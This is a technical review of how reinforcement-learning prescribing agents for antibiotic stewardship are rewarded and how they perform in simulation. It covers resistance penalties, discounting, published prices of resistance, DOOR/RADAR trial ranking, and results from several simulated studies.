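A short-sighted prescriber treats as long as the current patient can expect to gain. The expected gain is 0.7(1 − 2x), so prescribing rises until x reaches 0.5. At that point successes and failures cancel, and the town gets no net benefit from the drug. The net benefit is greatest when x is 0.25. *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship* uses a similar short-sighted rule as its baseline, to imitate doctors who decide from the patient's details and the visible resistance figures.

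Now let the community part be −x. The reward becomes

(1 − λ) × 0.7x(1 − 2x) − λx,

and it is highest at x = ¼[1 − λ/(0.7(1 − λ))], or at zero if that expression is negative. The table gives the results for 10,000 patients.

| Prescribing rule | Patients treated | Successes | Failures | Successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted prescriber | 5,000 | 1,750 | 1,750 | 0 |
| Best policy, λ = 0 | 2,500 | 1,313 | 438 | 875 |
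| Best policy, λ = 0.1 | 2,103 | 1,163 | 310 | 853 |
| Best policy, λ = 0.2 | 1,607 | 944 | 181 | 763 |
| Best policy, λ = 0.3 | 969 | 613 | 66 | 547 |
| Best policy, λ = 0.4 | 119 | 82 | 1 | 81 |
| Best policy, λ above about 0.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A small penalty does little harm here, because benefit changes slowly near its peak. The effect grows quickly as the penalty rises, and between 0.3 and 0.42 the best policy goes from treating one patient in ten to treating nobody. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, argues that researchers should test how sensitive the policy is to the reward's definition as a primary analysis. If small changes to the definition lead to very different policies, Zhao thinks the researchers have found a problem with their specification rather than a winning policy.

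Setting λ to zero doesn't remove judgments of this kind, because the individual part of the reward also contains weights. The short-sighted prescriber cures more people than the best policy does, and scores lower only because a failed treatment subtracts as much as a success adds. If failures carried no penalty, the best policy would treat half of patients. It would also treat half if an untreated infection carried a penalty of 1, the same as a failed treatment. In that case the benefit is 0.7[2x(1 − x) − 1], which has the same shape as the payoff in Colman and colleagues' game when all doctors behave alike.

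### Counting the same failure twice

In this town, resistance does harm only by making treatments fail, and B(x) already subtracts those failures. The effect of treating slightly more people shows where:

dB/dx = 0.7(1 − 2x) − 1.4x.

The term 0.7(1 − 2x) is the expected gain to the additional patients, and 1.4x is the loss to everyone else who gets the drug. They include 0.7x infected people, and each one whose infection becomes resistant loses 2 by going from a success to a failure. At the best share of 0.25, both terms equal 0.35.

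The short-sighted prescriber ignores the loss to others. Subtracting 0.35 from its reward for each prescription would correct this, because treatment would stop being worthwhile at exactly x = 0.25. An agent that maximises the town's long-run benefit doesn't need this deduction, because its reward already falls when later treatments fail. Adding the deduction counts that loss twice, so the agent treats only 12.5% of patients and total benefit falls by a quarter. The penalty in the table has the same fault. As λ rises, the policy gives up successful treatments to lower resistance, which has no value in this town beyond keeping later treatments effective.

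A penalty is therefore right only for harm that the rest of the reward leaves out. Discounting is one reason it may leave harm out. Suppose resistance in the town takes time to build up and fade, with a share ℓ of it leaking away at each step. A prescription then harms patients over many later steps, and an agent with discount factor γ counts only a share

s = γℓ / [1 − γ(1 − ℓ)]

of that harm. With ℓ at 1% and γ at 0.99, s is about one half. With γ at 0.95, it is 16%. The steady share of patients for which a small change no longer pays is 1/[2(1 + s)], or 33% and 43% in the two cases, compared with 25% for an agent that counts all the harm. The charge that would bring the agent back to 25% is 0.35(1 − s), which covers the missing part of the harm and nothing more.

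Health economists discount far less than this. In *Cost-effectiveness of biofire assay for respiratory infection testing*, Oppong, Gill and Roy (2026) discounted later costs and health gains at the recommended British rate of 3.5% a year. With one step per day, that is a discount factor of about 0.9999, and the agent in the town would count 99% of the harm. Because γ also affects how easily an agent learns, a designer may choose a daily factor of 0.99 without noticing that it is a judgment about patients, one that few people would defend.

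A short training episode has a similar effect. Episodes in the community simulator end after a fixed number of steps, and any resistance left at the end has no further effect on the agent's reward. With a 1% leak, only 26% of a prescription's total harm occurs in the next 30 steps, so the reward would omit most of the harm even for a prescription at the start of a 30-step episode. In longer episodes, the problem is limited to prescriptions near the end. A single penalty for the resistance remaining at the end could also account for the harm to later patients.

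The simulation leaves out some people harmed by resistance. Lee and Blumberg plan to connect several communities, with patients carrying resistant infections between them, but for now the agent's reward doesn't fall when resistance spreads beyond its own community. The simulator also has no patients who take antibiotics to prevent infection during surgery. A penalty for harm to these people wouldn't double-count any harm, but its proper size depends on what happens to them, so the designer has to estimate it from information outside the simulator.

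### What a heavier penalty guarantees

It seems obvious that an agent with a heavier penalty for resistance should end up with less of it. For an exact optimiser this is a theorem, and it holds however complicated the simulator is. Write B(π) for the expected total benefit under a policy π, and C(π) for the expected total of the penalised quantity. As long as λ is below 1, maximising the community simulator's reward is the same as maximising B − wC, with w = λ/(1 − λ). Let π₁ be a best policy at weight w₁ and π₂ a best policy at a larger weight w₂. Then:

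1. B(π₁) − w₁C(π₁) ≥ B(π₂) − w₁C(π₂), because π₁ is best at w₁.
2. B(π₂) − w₂C(π₂) ≥ B(π₁) − w₂C(π₁), because π₂ is best at w₂.
3. Adding the two lines and cancelling the benefits gives (w₂ − w₁)C(π₁) ≥ (w₂ − w₁)C(π₂).
4. Since w₂ − w₁ is positive, C(π₁) ≥ C(π₂).

If w₁ is not negative, line 1 then implies that B(π₁) ≥ B(π₂). A heavier penalty therefore cannot improve clinical benefit either, if B measures that benefit correctly and both policies are exact optima.

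The proof holds only if both policies are truly optimal over the same set of policies, in the same simulator and from the same starting conditions, and only the weight in the reward changes. C must also be exactly what the reward penalises, with the same discounting. If the penalty uses reported resistance, for example, true resistance may rise while the reported total falls. If the penalty adds up resistance over every day of an episode, the level on the last day may be higher under the heavier penalty even though the total is not.

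PPO doesn't guarantee an exact optimum, so a trained agent can break the rule. In Lee and Liu's ward, the heaviest penalty came with the most resistance. Either at least one of the conditions failed, or resistance at the end of the run changed differently from the total that the reward penalised.

### Putting a price on resistance

Health economists have tried to estimate the harm that a simulator leaves out by dividing the societal cost of resistance among prescriptions. In *The hidden societal cost of antibiotic resistance per antibiotic prescribed*, Michaelidis, Fine and colleagues (2016) estimated this cost at $13 per outpatient prescription in the United States, with a range of $3 to $95. Hospital care accounts for $9 of the $13. To calculate the hospital portion, they started with $41 billion a year in hospital costs for resistant infections and attributed 35% of it to the resistance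 rather than to the infection itself. They assigned 20% of that share to human use, because animals received 80% of antibiotics by weight, and then assigned 80% of the human portion to outpatients. Dividing the result by 263 million prescriptions gives $8.73. Without the deduction for animals, it would be about $44.

Michaelidis and colleagues assumed that every outpatient prescription does equal harm. When they assumed instead that a broad-spectrum drug does twice as much harm as a narrow-spectrum one, the cost came to $17 for a broad-spectrum prescription and $9 for a narrow-spectrum one, but they chose the factor of two arbitrarily. They left out the cost of developing new antibiotics to avoid counting the same harm twice.

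Shrestha, Cooper and colleagues (2018), in *Enumerating the economic cost of antimicrobial resistance per antibiotic consumed*, estimated separate costs for each class of drug in Thailand and the United States. For a drug d, the cost per dose is

cost(d) = Σ ρ × (D + I) / Q,

where the sum covers each of five bacteria in which they assumed the drug promotes resistance. D is the additional cost of treating resistant infections and I is the lost production from deaths, which they valued at ten working years per death. Q is the yearly consumption of all drugs assumed to promote resistance in that bacterium. The factor ρ is meant to be the share of the cost that human antibiotic use causes. Shrestha and colleagues set it to the correlation between antibiotic use and resistance across 44 countries, which ranged from 0.27 to 0.52. A correlation shows how closely two quantities move together, which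 is not the same as the share of one that the other causes, so this step is weak.

Their results would make a poor penalty for a prescribing agent. In the United States, a course of a narrow-spectrum penicillin carries a resistance cost of $18.60, compared with $9.30 for a broad-spectrum penicillin and $2.70 for a carbapenem, one of the drugs that doctors try to keep in reserve. An agent penalized by these amounts would have an incentive to choose the carbapenem. The ranking comes partly from course length and partly from the method, which measures the current harm from resistance. Resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* causes most of the American cost, and Shrestha and colleagues assumed that carbapenems do not contribute to it. They acknowledge that their approach leaves out the effects of any future spread of resistance to last-line drugs, and that forecasting these would require stronger and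 more contestable assumptions.

Estimates from other studies differ enormously. *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of the Use of Point-of-Care C-Reactive Protein Testing* lists £0.15, £4.77 and £17.83 per prescription, depending on whether the underlying data are European, American or global. Shrestha and colleagues cite an earlier American figure of $35 for a course of amoxicillin. Oppong and colleagues divided a forecast global loss of $2.8 trillion a year among about 8 billion prescriptions, then scaled the result down by a factor from Shrestha and colleagues to get £105.76 per prescription, for a course of antibiotics that costs £1.84 to buy. They also tried £7.45 for broad-spectrum and £14.89 for narrow-spectrum drugs, which carries the odd American ordering into a British evaluation. The diagnostic test they were assessing saved money at every one of these prices.

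A prescribing policy could depend heavily on which published price for resistance it uses. Suppose a cure is worth one hundredth of a year in full health, an invented figure. At the threshold of £20,000 per healthy year that Oppong and colleagues use, one cure is worth £200. If the short-sighted prescriber in the town has to pay £0.15 per prescription, half of patients still get the drug. At £7.45 the share is 47%, and at £105.76 it is 12%. The published prices cover most of the range between the worst overuse and severe restriction. Oppong and colleagues write that there is no consensus on how to choose among the methods.

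These figures are also averages, whereas the reward should penalize a prescriber for the additional harm that one more prescription causes. The two differ widely near the top of the community simulator's S-shaped curve, where the average harm per prescription is high but one more prescription adds almost no harm.

### Ranking patients instead of pricing harm

Researchers face the same trade-off when they compare short and long courses of antibiotics in clinical trials. Evans, Rubin and Follmann (2015), in *Desirability of Outcome Ranking (DOOR)*, describe a method that doesn't require an explicit weight on antibiotic use. DOOR places each patient in one of several ordered categories according to their overall clinical result. An added rule, response adjusted for duration of antibiotic risk (RADAR), ranks patients within the same category, placing those who took antibiotics for fewer days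 higher.

The SHORTEN-2 trial of 7 against 14 days of treatment for bloodstream infections with *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* uses five categories. According to *Study protocol for a randomized clinical trial to assess 7 versus 14-days*, they run from cure without incident, through cure with a relapse, cure with a severe adverse event and no cure, to death. Researchers then compare every patient in one group with every patient in the other. As Hamasaki, He and colleagues (2025) explain in *A patient-centric paradigm and tool for clinical research*, the result is

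DOOR probability = (better results + ½ × ties) / (n₁ × n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. A value of 50% favours neither treatment.

A worse clinical category outweighs any number of days saved when two patients are compared, but days saved can still decide a whole trial because so many pairs tie on the clinical result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 7 days of treatment fail in 15% of patients and 14 days fail in 5%, and that "cured" and "not cured" are the only categories. DOOR alone counts each tie as half a win, which gives the short course a 45% probability of the better outcome, slightly unfavourable. RADAR counts every tie as a win for the short course, so the probability rises to 86%, although the short course fails three times as often. The short course would remain ahead until more than half of its patients were not cured.

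This can happen in more realistic settings. In simulated trials of amoxicillin against placebo, DOOR/RADAR ranked placebo first even when amoxicillin worked better. Ties are common in real data, too. Hamasaki and colleagues apply a five-level DOOR scale, without RADAR, to a trial of doripenem against levofloxacin for urinary infections. From the patient counts they publish, the DOOR probability for doripenem is 51%, and 55% of all pairs are ties that a tie-breaking rule would have decided.

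As worded, the SHORTEN-2 protocol also ranks patients who died by their days of treatment, so someone who died on day 3 could rank above someone who died on day 10. *Combination of Antistaphylococcal β-Lactam With Standard Therapy Compared to Standard Therapy Alone* avoids this by giving everyone who died the same lowest rank. It also breaks ties by length of hospital stay in a separate analysis. Counting days gives a day of a broad-spectrum drug the same weight as a day of a narrow-spectrum one, and *Beyond Accuracy* mentions scores that reflect a drug's spectrum as a possible alternative.

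Phillips, Morris and Walker (2015) questioned the method in *DOOR/RADAR: A Gateway Into the Unknown?* Defenders of DOOR/RADAR point to problems with the usual alternative, a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by no more than a chosen margin. *Which Trial Do We Need?* asks how anyone could choose an acceptable increase in deaths for critically ill patients with sepsis. It proposes a trial that uses DOOR/RADAR and favours the shorter course if clinical outcomes are comparable, because that course may have benefits the trial doesn't measure, including less pressure towards resistance.

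In trials of shorter antibiotic treatment, the non-inferiority margin sets how much worse patients' outcomes may be in exchange for less antibiotic use, though researchers seldom describe it that way. REBEL EM's *Is 7 Days Enough?* reports that the BALANCE trial, which compared 7 with 14 days of treatment, allowed for up to one additional death in every 25 patients. *Antibiotic duration for common bacterial infections*, a systematic review, found an average margin of 10% among the 76 non-inferiority trials that reported one, with a range from 0.35% to 25%. A wide range is expected because outcomes differ from trial to trial, but it also leaves researchers a lot of freedom in choosing a margin.

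Hamasaki and colleagues propose partial credit to address the worry that a large gain in something minor could offset a small loss in something important. Researchers grade each category from 100 for the best result to 0 for death, then compare average grades. In the invented trial above, if an uncured survivor gets 50, the short course averages 92.5 and the long one 97.5. Anyone who still prefers the short course must think a week less of antibiotics is worth more than five points, on a scale where a patient's life is worth 100. Researchers can vary the grades to see when the preferred treatment changes.

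A prescribing agent that followed the DOOR/RADAR order would consider resistance only when two drugs had the same expected clinical result. Exact ties would almost never occur, so the designer would have to decide how small a clinical difference counts as a tie, which means choosing a non-inferiority margin.

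## What agents learn when only patient outcomes are rewarded

Lee and Blumberg set the resistance weight λ to 0 in all their prescribing experiments, so high resistance never directly reduced an agent's reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship*, dated 6 May 2026, presents this setting as a test of whether agents would learn to preserve antibiotics simply because resistance makes later treatments fail. Some did, but their success depended heavily on prescribing rules that the researchers had written for them, and they preserved antibiotics partly by leaving many infected patients untreated.

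### Flat agents, managers and the greedy rule

The researchers trained four kinds of agent with PPO. A *flat* agent directly picks a drug, or none, for each patient. A *hierarchical* agent has a manager that chooses among "workers", which are fixed prescribing rules that the researchers wrote by hand. Each worker estimates the expected reward of every available action from the patient's visible attributes and then applies its rule, such as giving drug A to high-risk patients or withholding treatment from low-risk ones. Training changes only the manager, which learns which worker to use given the current resistance and patients. It can choose among 9 workers when there is one drug and 15 when there are two.

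Lee and Blumberg chose this design because the harm from a prescription may appear many steps later. A flat agent has to learn which of its earlier choices caused a failure. A manager chooses among whole strategies, so it has less to learn.

Both designs come with and without memory. Agents without memory use only the current observation to decide. *Recurrent* agents also carry information forward from earlier steps, using a type of neural network called an LSTM (long short-term memory). Memory could help when the resistance data are old, because the agent can keep its own estimate of what has happened since the last update.

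For each experiment, the researchers used an automated search to choose the training settings. The search tested candidates with five random seeds, which fix the simulator's chance events, and favoured settings that gave a high average reward with little variation. The researchers then trained 20 copies of the agent and ran each copy three times with new seeds. The totals below are medians over these 60 runs, which are not 60 independent tests of the training method because they come from only 20 trained agents.

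The comparison is a *greedy* rule that does not learn. For each patient, it calculates the expected reward of every drug from the visible information and prescribes the one with the highest. If no drug has a positive expected reward, the patient gets no drug.

Lee and Blumberg tested the prescribers with one drug, with two drugs, and with two drugs with cross-resistance. Across four sets of experiments, they varied the patients and the quality of the information but not the reward function.

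### Results with accurate information

The first set of scenarios uses identical patients, each with a 70% chance of infection, and accurate resistance data. Under the greedy rule, resistance to every drug in all three scenarios rose to 0.326 or 0.327 and stayed there, although the two drugs differ and cross-resistance changes how resistance builds up. The levels match because the rule prescribes a drug only while the expected reward is positive. Prescribing raises resistance until the expected reward is no longer positive, and the rule then withholds the drug until resistance dips. The resistance level at which prescribing stops depends on what the reward adds for a success and deducts for a failure, not on how fast resistance rises and fades.

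At a resistance level of 0.327, the drug still works against 67% of infections. If side effects matter little, the greedy rule stops prescribing at that level only if the penalty for a failure is about twice the reward for a success (0.673 / 0.327 = 2.06). A doctor with only one drug, and a patient who probably has a bacterial infection, might well prescribe a drug that works two times out of three. Short-sighted prescribing by real doctors could therefore push resistance higher than the greedy rule does, although the report calls the rule clinically realistic.

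Flat agents had limited success with one drug. Resistance levelled off, but at very different levels in different copies. With two drugs, they did poorly despite having complete information. Many of the infections they treated were resistant to the drug they chose, and results again varied widely between copies. Hierarchical agents learned much more consistently and kept resistance well below the level under the greedy rule. The table shows total reward (higher is better) for the experiments in which Lee and Blumberg tabulate it.

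| Experiment | Prescriber | One drug | Two drugs | Two drugs with cross-resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical patients, accurate data | Greedy rule | −218.5 | −123.8 | −154.4 |
| | Hierarchical agent | −209.4 | −95.5 | −126.4 |
| Identical patients, poor resistance data | Hierarchical, no memory | −215.2 | −102.7 | −138.9 |
| | Hierarchical, with memory | −206.2 | −100.4 | −126.8 |
| Two risk groups, accurate risk estimates | Greedy rule | −269.8 | −129.4 | −175.7 |
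| | Hierarchical agent | −179.3 | +14.8 | −32.9 |
| Two risk groups, exaggerated estimates | Greedy rule | −205.8 | −40.5 | −81.6 |
| | Hierarchical agent | −174.8 | +33.4 | −19.5 |
| Two risk groups, compressed estimates | Greedy rule | −270.8 | −138.2 | −185.7 |
| | Hierarchical agent | −184.4 | −9.9 | −38.0 |

The report also gives percentage changes, which mislead on a scale that crosses zero. A hierarchical agent that improves from −95.5 to +14.8 gains more than 100% (110 points), while one that improves from −209.4 to −179.3 gains 14% (30 points). The zero point is arbitrary, because adding one point per patient to every total would change all the percentages without changing which policy is best.

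In the first set, the hierarchical agents beat the greedy rule by 9 points with one drug and by 28 in both two-drug scenarios. Adding a second drug mattered more than learning did, improving the greedy rule's total by 95 points, or by 64 with cross-resistance. In later experiments, Lee and Blumberg observed that both kinds of prescriber tend to use whichever drug has less resistance, switching rapidly so that each drug has time to recover. Cross-resistance reduces this benefit because using one drug also promotes resistance to the one being rested.

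The hierarchical agents had a simpler learning problem than the flat ones, and their workers already contained sensible prescribing rules. The experiments do not show how much of the improvement came from these rules and how much from learning when to use them. Running each worker alone for a whole episode would help separate the two. If the best single worker scored as well as the trained manager, its hand-written rule would account for most of the improvement.

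### Prescribing in bursts after each data update

In the second set, the patients are still identical, but the resistance data arrive only every 90 steps, are noisy, and understate resistance. The hierarchical agents without memory lost 6 to 13 points compared with those given accurate data. Adding memory recovered most or all of the loss in two of the three scenarios. With or without memory, the agents kept resistance at about the same levels as agents with accurate data.

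With one drug, the agent with memory and poor data scored −206.2, slightly better than the −209.4 scored by the agent with accurate data and no memory. Poor data cannot raise the best achievable reward, because an agent with accurate data could add the errors itself. Memory could help a little, for example by letting the agent track how close the episode is to its end. If memory doesn't explain the difference, either the agent with accurate data had not found the best policy or the difference is due to chance.

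The flat agents, by contrast, prescribed for a short period after each update to the resistance data and then cut back until the next one. With two drugs, the agent without memory alternated cleanly between them on the same schedule. Memory made the pattern less pronounced and, surprisingly, gave worse results in the one-drug scenario and in the two-drug scenario without cross-resistance. Because patients are identical and the resistance reading doesn't change between reports, an agent without memory can follow such a schedule only if its observations indicate how old the data is.

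Some caution with old data makes sense because the agent's estimate of resistance is best right after an update. Its prescriptions then raise resistance without changing the reading, so each further prescription is riskier. But the resulting policy treats one patient and turns away an identical one who arrives a month later, only because of the reporting schedule. The reward is a total over all patients, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

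Incomplete learning explains the bursts better than a flaw in the reward does, because the bursts were a poor way to earn that reward. With two drugs, the greedy rule beat the flat agents, although the poor data hurt it too. The hierarchical agents did well without bursts.

When λ is 0, the resistance figures don't enter the reward, so the bursts are not an attempt to improve them either. With a positive λ, similar timing could increase the reward. If 1% of the resistance pressure leaked out per step, a pause of 70 steps would remove half of it before the next reading. An agent could then prescribe heavily after each update and pause to keep the next reported figure low. Whether agents would learn to do this is conjecture.

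### Leaving "low-risk" patients untreated

The third set uses equal numbers of high-risk and low-risk patients, whose infection probabilities average 0.84 and 0.56. On average, the patients otherwise match the identical patients in the first set, so the totals are comparable. The greedy rule did worse than before, even though it now had useful information about individual patients. It lost 51 points with one drug, 6 with two and 21 with cross-resistance, while the hierarchical agents gained 30, 110 and 93.

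These agents concentrated treatment on the high-risk group and withheld it from almost all low-risk patients. Lee and Blumberg call this selective triage and trace it to managers that mostly chose workers with a moderate threshold for infection probability, which separates the two groups.

In an average group of 100 patients, however, 42 high-risk and 28 low-risk patients are infected. Treating only the high-risk group leaves 40% of infections untreated, although some of these will clear up on their own.

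Whether that is good stewardship depends partly on how much the reward deducts for an untreated infection. The greedy rule's results imply that it deducts something, though the amount can't be worked out from the totals. With accurate data, the rule prescribes only when the expected reward is positive. If untreated patients scored zero, its expected total could not be negative, yet its median totals in the first set were −218.5, −123.8 and −154.4. The same reasoning holds if the rule compares treatment with no treatment rather than with zero.

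An invented clinic shows why the size of the penalty for an untreated infection matters. Its patients come from the same two groups, and everyone in a group has that group's average risk. The clinic has one drug, and resistance settles at half the share of patients treated. The reward is 1 for a successful treatment, −1 for a failed one and −u for an untreated infection. At every value of u in the table, the best policy treats all high-risk patients, but its treatment of low-risk patients varies with u. The table's counts are per 10,000 patients.

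| Cost of an untreated infection (u) | Low-risk patients treated | Successes | Failed treatments | Untreated infections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3,150 | 1,050 | 2,800 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3,369 | 1,531 | 2,100 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 3,500 | 2,100 | 1,400 |
| 1 | 75% | 3,544 | 2,756 | 700 |

When u is 1, the penalty for a persistent infection is the same whether or not the patient got a drug, and the clinic treats three quarters of its low-risk patients. When u is 0, it treats none of them and cures 394 fewer people. Each policy is the best for its reward, so better training would not change the result.

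The agents' behaviour alone doesn't prove that their reward undervalued untreated infections. If resistance in the invented clinic settled at the share of patients treated, instead of half that share, the best policy would treat no low-risk patients even with u at 1. The drug would lose its effect so quickly that the clinic should save it for the patients most likely to need it. To tell these two causes apart, readers need the deduction for untreated infections, the resistance curve and the number of infected patients who got no drug. Lee and Blumberg record that number separately from failed treatments.

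### Why wrong risk estimates improved the results

Lee and Blumberg also distorted the risk estimates. Exaggerated estimates made high-risk patients appear riskier and low-risk patients safer than they were, while compressed estimates made the two groups appear more alike. The hierarchical agents did slightly worse with compressed estimates than with accurate ones, but exaggerated estimates raised their totals by 4.5 points with one drug, 18.6 with two and 13.4 with cross-resistance.

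An agent that could learn any rule would not gain from exaggerated estimates if it could undo the exaggeration. Suppose the simulator doubles each estimated infection probability's distance from 0.70, so that a true probability of 0.60 appears as 0.50, and the best policy with these estimates is to treat anyone at 0.50 or above. An agent with accurate estimates can treat the same people by using a threshold of 0.60. It earns the same reward, so its best policy must be at least as good. If the exaggeration also loses information, for example by capping estimates at 1, that loss can only make the estimates less useful.

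The one exception is when the simulator shifts all estimates up for one group and down for the other. The exaggerated estimate may then identify a patient's group better than the accurate probability does, which could help if the groups differ in some other way that matters for treatment and that the agent cannot see.

The fixed workers are a more likely explanation. In the example above, a worker with a threshold of 50% would start treating at a true probability of 60% once the estimates were exaggerated. This would give the manager a stricter rule that its library might otherwise lack. That rule would improve the policy, even though the distortion adds no information about patients.

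The greedy rule's results support this explanation. Exaggerated estimates improved its totals by 64, 89 and 94 points over accurate ones, even though the rule cannot learn. The report describes the advantage as more pronounced for hierarchical agents, but its totals show the opposite. Lee and Blumberg suspect that exaggeration makes low-risk patients appear less worth treating, so the greedy rule prescribes less to them and preserves the drugs' effectiveness. If so, exaggeration partly offsets the rule's tendency to overprescribe, which comes from ignoring the future.

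The researchers think the effect on hierarchical agents is more active, because the greater apparent separation reinforces a learned tendency to withhold treatment. One test would be to keep the estimates accurate and give the manager workers with many more thresholds. If exaggerating the estimates then stopped helping, the original library of workers was probably too restrictive. Chance differences in training could also explain some of the smaller gains.

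The report suggests that overstating risk differences may be preferable where undertreating a low-risk patient does relatively little harm. Even then, a hospital could get the same effect by raising its treatment threshold, without giving doctors false estimates.

Less precise information can also help when there is more than one prescriber. *A game theoretic approach reveals that discretizing clinical information can reduce antibiotic misuse* models two physicians whose prescribing uses up a drug's effectiveness. Under some conditions, giving them broad categories of infection risk instead of precise estimates leads both to treat only patients in the high category, and neither gains by treating more people. The model includes only one choice, whether to treat, and only two players, a limitation noted in the paper. Coarser information helps in this model because each physician's interests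 conflict with what is best for both together. This conflict can't explain the gain by Lee and Blumberg's agent, which prescribes alone.

### Ten patients at a time

The fourth set combines noisy patient information with delayed, noisy resistance data. It also raises the number of patients per step from one to ten and varies all their attributes. Under these conditions, the greedy rule drove resistance towards 100% and the drugs lost most of their effect.

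Both kinds of hierarchical agent prescribed much less than the greedy rule and kept resistance low. Lee and Blumberg's plots also show more successful treatments and fewer failures over the whole episode, so patients as a group gained from the restraint, although some went untreated. In the two-drug scenarios, the agent without memory did slightly better than the one with memory, possibly because the noisier observations made resistance harder to estimate reliably.

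The researchers attribute the greedy rule's collapse to the number of patients. With one patient per step, the rule allows at most 90 prescriptions between resistance readings. With ten, it allows up to 900. A high reading should stop the prescribing, so most of the damage probably occurs between readings and then fades slowly, as the leaky-balloon model allows.

However, the fourth set changes the patients and the information as well as the number of patients. Running the greedy rule with ten identical patients per step and accurate data would show how much the number matters by itself. A fairer comparison for the agents would be a rule that also accounts for the data's age, for instance by limiting prescriptions between readings. The large gap in this set shows the danger of applying a short-sighted rule to old data at high volume, but it is weaker evidence that a hospital needs reinforcement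 learning to avoid that danger.

### Why one prescriber learned restraint

The agents learned to preserve antibiotics without a resistance penalty because they also treated later patients, and failed treatments in those patients lowered the agents' reward. If an agent gives enough weight to future rewards and training links those failures to earlier prescriptions, prescribing sparingly increases its total reward. Lee and Blumberg conclude that suitable agents can learn to account for the long-term effects of prescribing without a separate reward for stewardship.

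This conclusion depends on having one central prescriber. Suppose that N prescribers divide the patients of a town equally, and each earns reward only from its own patients. As in the earlier one-drug example, resistance settles at the share of all patients treated, and successes and failures count equally. Each prescriber now bears only 1/N of the harm that its prescriptions cause. When none of them can gain by changing its own prescribing, the share treated is

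x = N / [2(N + 1)],

and the town gets a fraction

4N / (N + 1)²

of the greatest possible net benefit. A single prescriber treats 25% of patients and achieves the full benefit. Two prescribers treat 33% and achieve 89% of it. With ten, the share treated rises to 45% and the town gets only a third of the possible benefit, even if all ten are perfectly farsighted.

As N grows, the result approaches that of a prescriber who ignores how resistance affects later patients. Doctors in the game by Colman and colleagues face the same incentive. *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens* suggests changing it through monitoring, feedback to prescribers and penalties for inappropriate use, combined with better diagnosis.

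For the single farsighted agent in the town, a resistance penalty would count the same harm twice, because the agent's reward already includes it. With ten separate agents, nine tenths of the harm falls outside each agent's reward, and a penalty could add the missing part. At the best level of treatment, the right penalty in the town would be 0.315 per prescription, compared with a reward of 1 for a success. An agent trained alone at λ = 0 may therefore appear to need no penalty, even though copies of it in separate clinics would need one.

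Hospitals that share patients face a version of this problem. *Economic and Behavioral Influencers of Vaccination and Antimicrobial Use* reports a theoretical study in which more hospitals relied on others' infection control as the network grew, unless they coordinated. *The economics of managing evolution* adds that one hospital's stewardship may lower resistance in the wider community and so change how much other hospitals gain from their own stewardship. In its model, stewardship is worthwhile for a manager only if the percentage benefit exceeds the percentage cost, and both the benefit and the cost can depend on how many other managers practise it.

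Perolat, Beattie and Leibo (2017) studied a similar problem outside medicine in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. They trained groups of agents that learned independently while drawing on one shared resource, and examined how the resource's survival relates to inequality among the agents and to whether some can exclude others.

A more recent study, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), included a medical task, though not prescribing. It compared one central language-model agent serving all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In a fully booked simulated clinic, agents had to fit in urgent patients and rebook the routine patients they displaced. When information about the urgent cases arrived in pieces, the central agent based on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 85% of cases, compared with 70% for the team.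 On another task, where users shared a limited computing budget, the central agent achieved 64% of the best possible result and the team 30%.

Some of these failures had causes other than conflicting incentives. In the clinic, the team often had all the facts about an urgent patient but still booked a later appointment instead of moving a routine one. Explicit instructions about urgent bookings raised the team's success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 71% to 95%, above the central agent's 84% without those instructions. The agents followed instructions rather than learning from rewards within the task, so the results cannot predict how trained prescribers would behave. They suggest that separate agents can sometimes coordinate well if they all have the right rules.

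Lee and Blumberg list the use of a single prescriber as a limitation and plan to train several agents that each see only their own patients and local resistance data. If those agents are also trained at λ = 0, and each is rewarded only for its own patients, the town calculation predicts that they will prescribe more than a single agent responsible for all the patients.

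## What agents learn when resistance and drug choice are scored directly

Lee and Blumberg left resistance out of their agents' reward to see whether the agents would learn restraint anyway. On Lee and Liu's simulated ward, by contrast, the agent loses points when resistance is high and gains or loses points for choosing particular drugs. The trained agent beat random prescribing on both resistance and cures. But the points for choosing the broad-spectrum drug are so large that they probably explain most of the agent's prescribing pattern.

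### Four goals and three kinds of prescriber

In outline, the reward for one patient on one day is

R = w₁(E + B) − w₂ × 20η × F² − w₃C − w₄A.

E reflects the fall in the patient's bacterial load, and B is a bonus or deduction that depends on the drug and the infection's severity. F is the mean resistant fraction on the ward, C is the drug's cost, and A is its adverse effects. The resistance weight η is 0.4 in the main experiment.

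Because the penalty depends on the square of F, a small rise in resistance increases the penalty almost five times as much when the ward average is 48% as when it is 10%, the starting level in every episode. The agent therefore has the weakest incentive to limit resistance in the first days, when few patients carry resistant bacteria and preventing their spread would help most.

The weights w₁ to w₄ depend on the prescriber. Half of the simulated prescribers have a "guideline" profile, with weights of 1.9 for efficacy, 1.8 for resistance, 0.3 for cost and 0.1 for adverse effects. Another 30% are "conservative" (1.8, 2.0, 0.3 and 0.1, in the same order) and 20% are "aggressive" (2.0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2). Only the aggressive profile differs much, because it gives resistance very little weight.

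The agent cannot see which profile applies and uses one policy for all of them. If the profile does not depend on the patient, the best policy is the one that would suit a single prescriber with the average weights (1.89, 1.54, 0.28 and 0.12). The mixture then amounts to a guideline prescriber who gives resistance about 14% less weight. Lee and Liu acknowledge that the differences between prescribers appear in the reward but not in the agent's behaviour.

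The bonus B is 15 when a severe patient gets Drug 2, the broad-spectrum drug, and 5.5 when a moderate patient does. If a mild patient gets Drug 2, the agent loses 80.

### Training and results

The policy is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Lee and Liu trained the main policy for four million more steps from an earlier trained version. They also trained policies with η at 0.2, 1.5 and 3.5 from that same version, for six million steps each. They then ran every policy for 50 episodes of 30 days. The table compares the main policy with one that picks drugs at random.

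| | Random prescribing | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean resistant fraction on day 30 | 62.63% | 48.24% |
| Cured, among patients ever infected | 32.85% | 48.18% |
| Drug 0 chosen | 33.20% | 40.06% |
| Drug 1 chosen | 33.31% | 3.33% |
| Drug 2 chosen | 33.50% | 56.61% |
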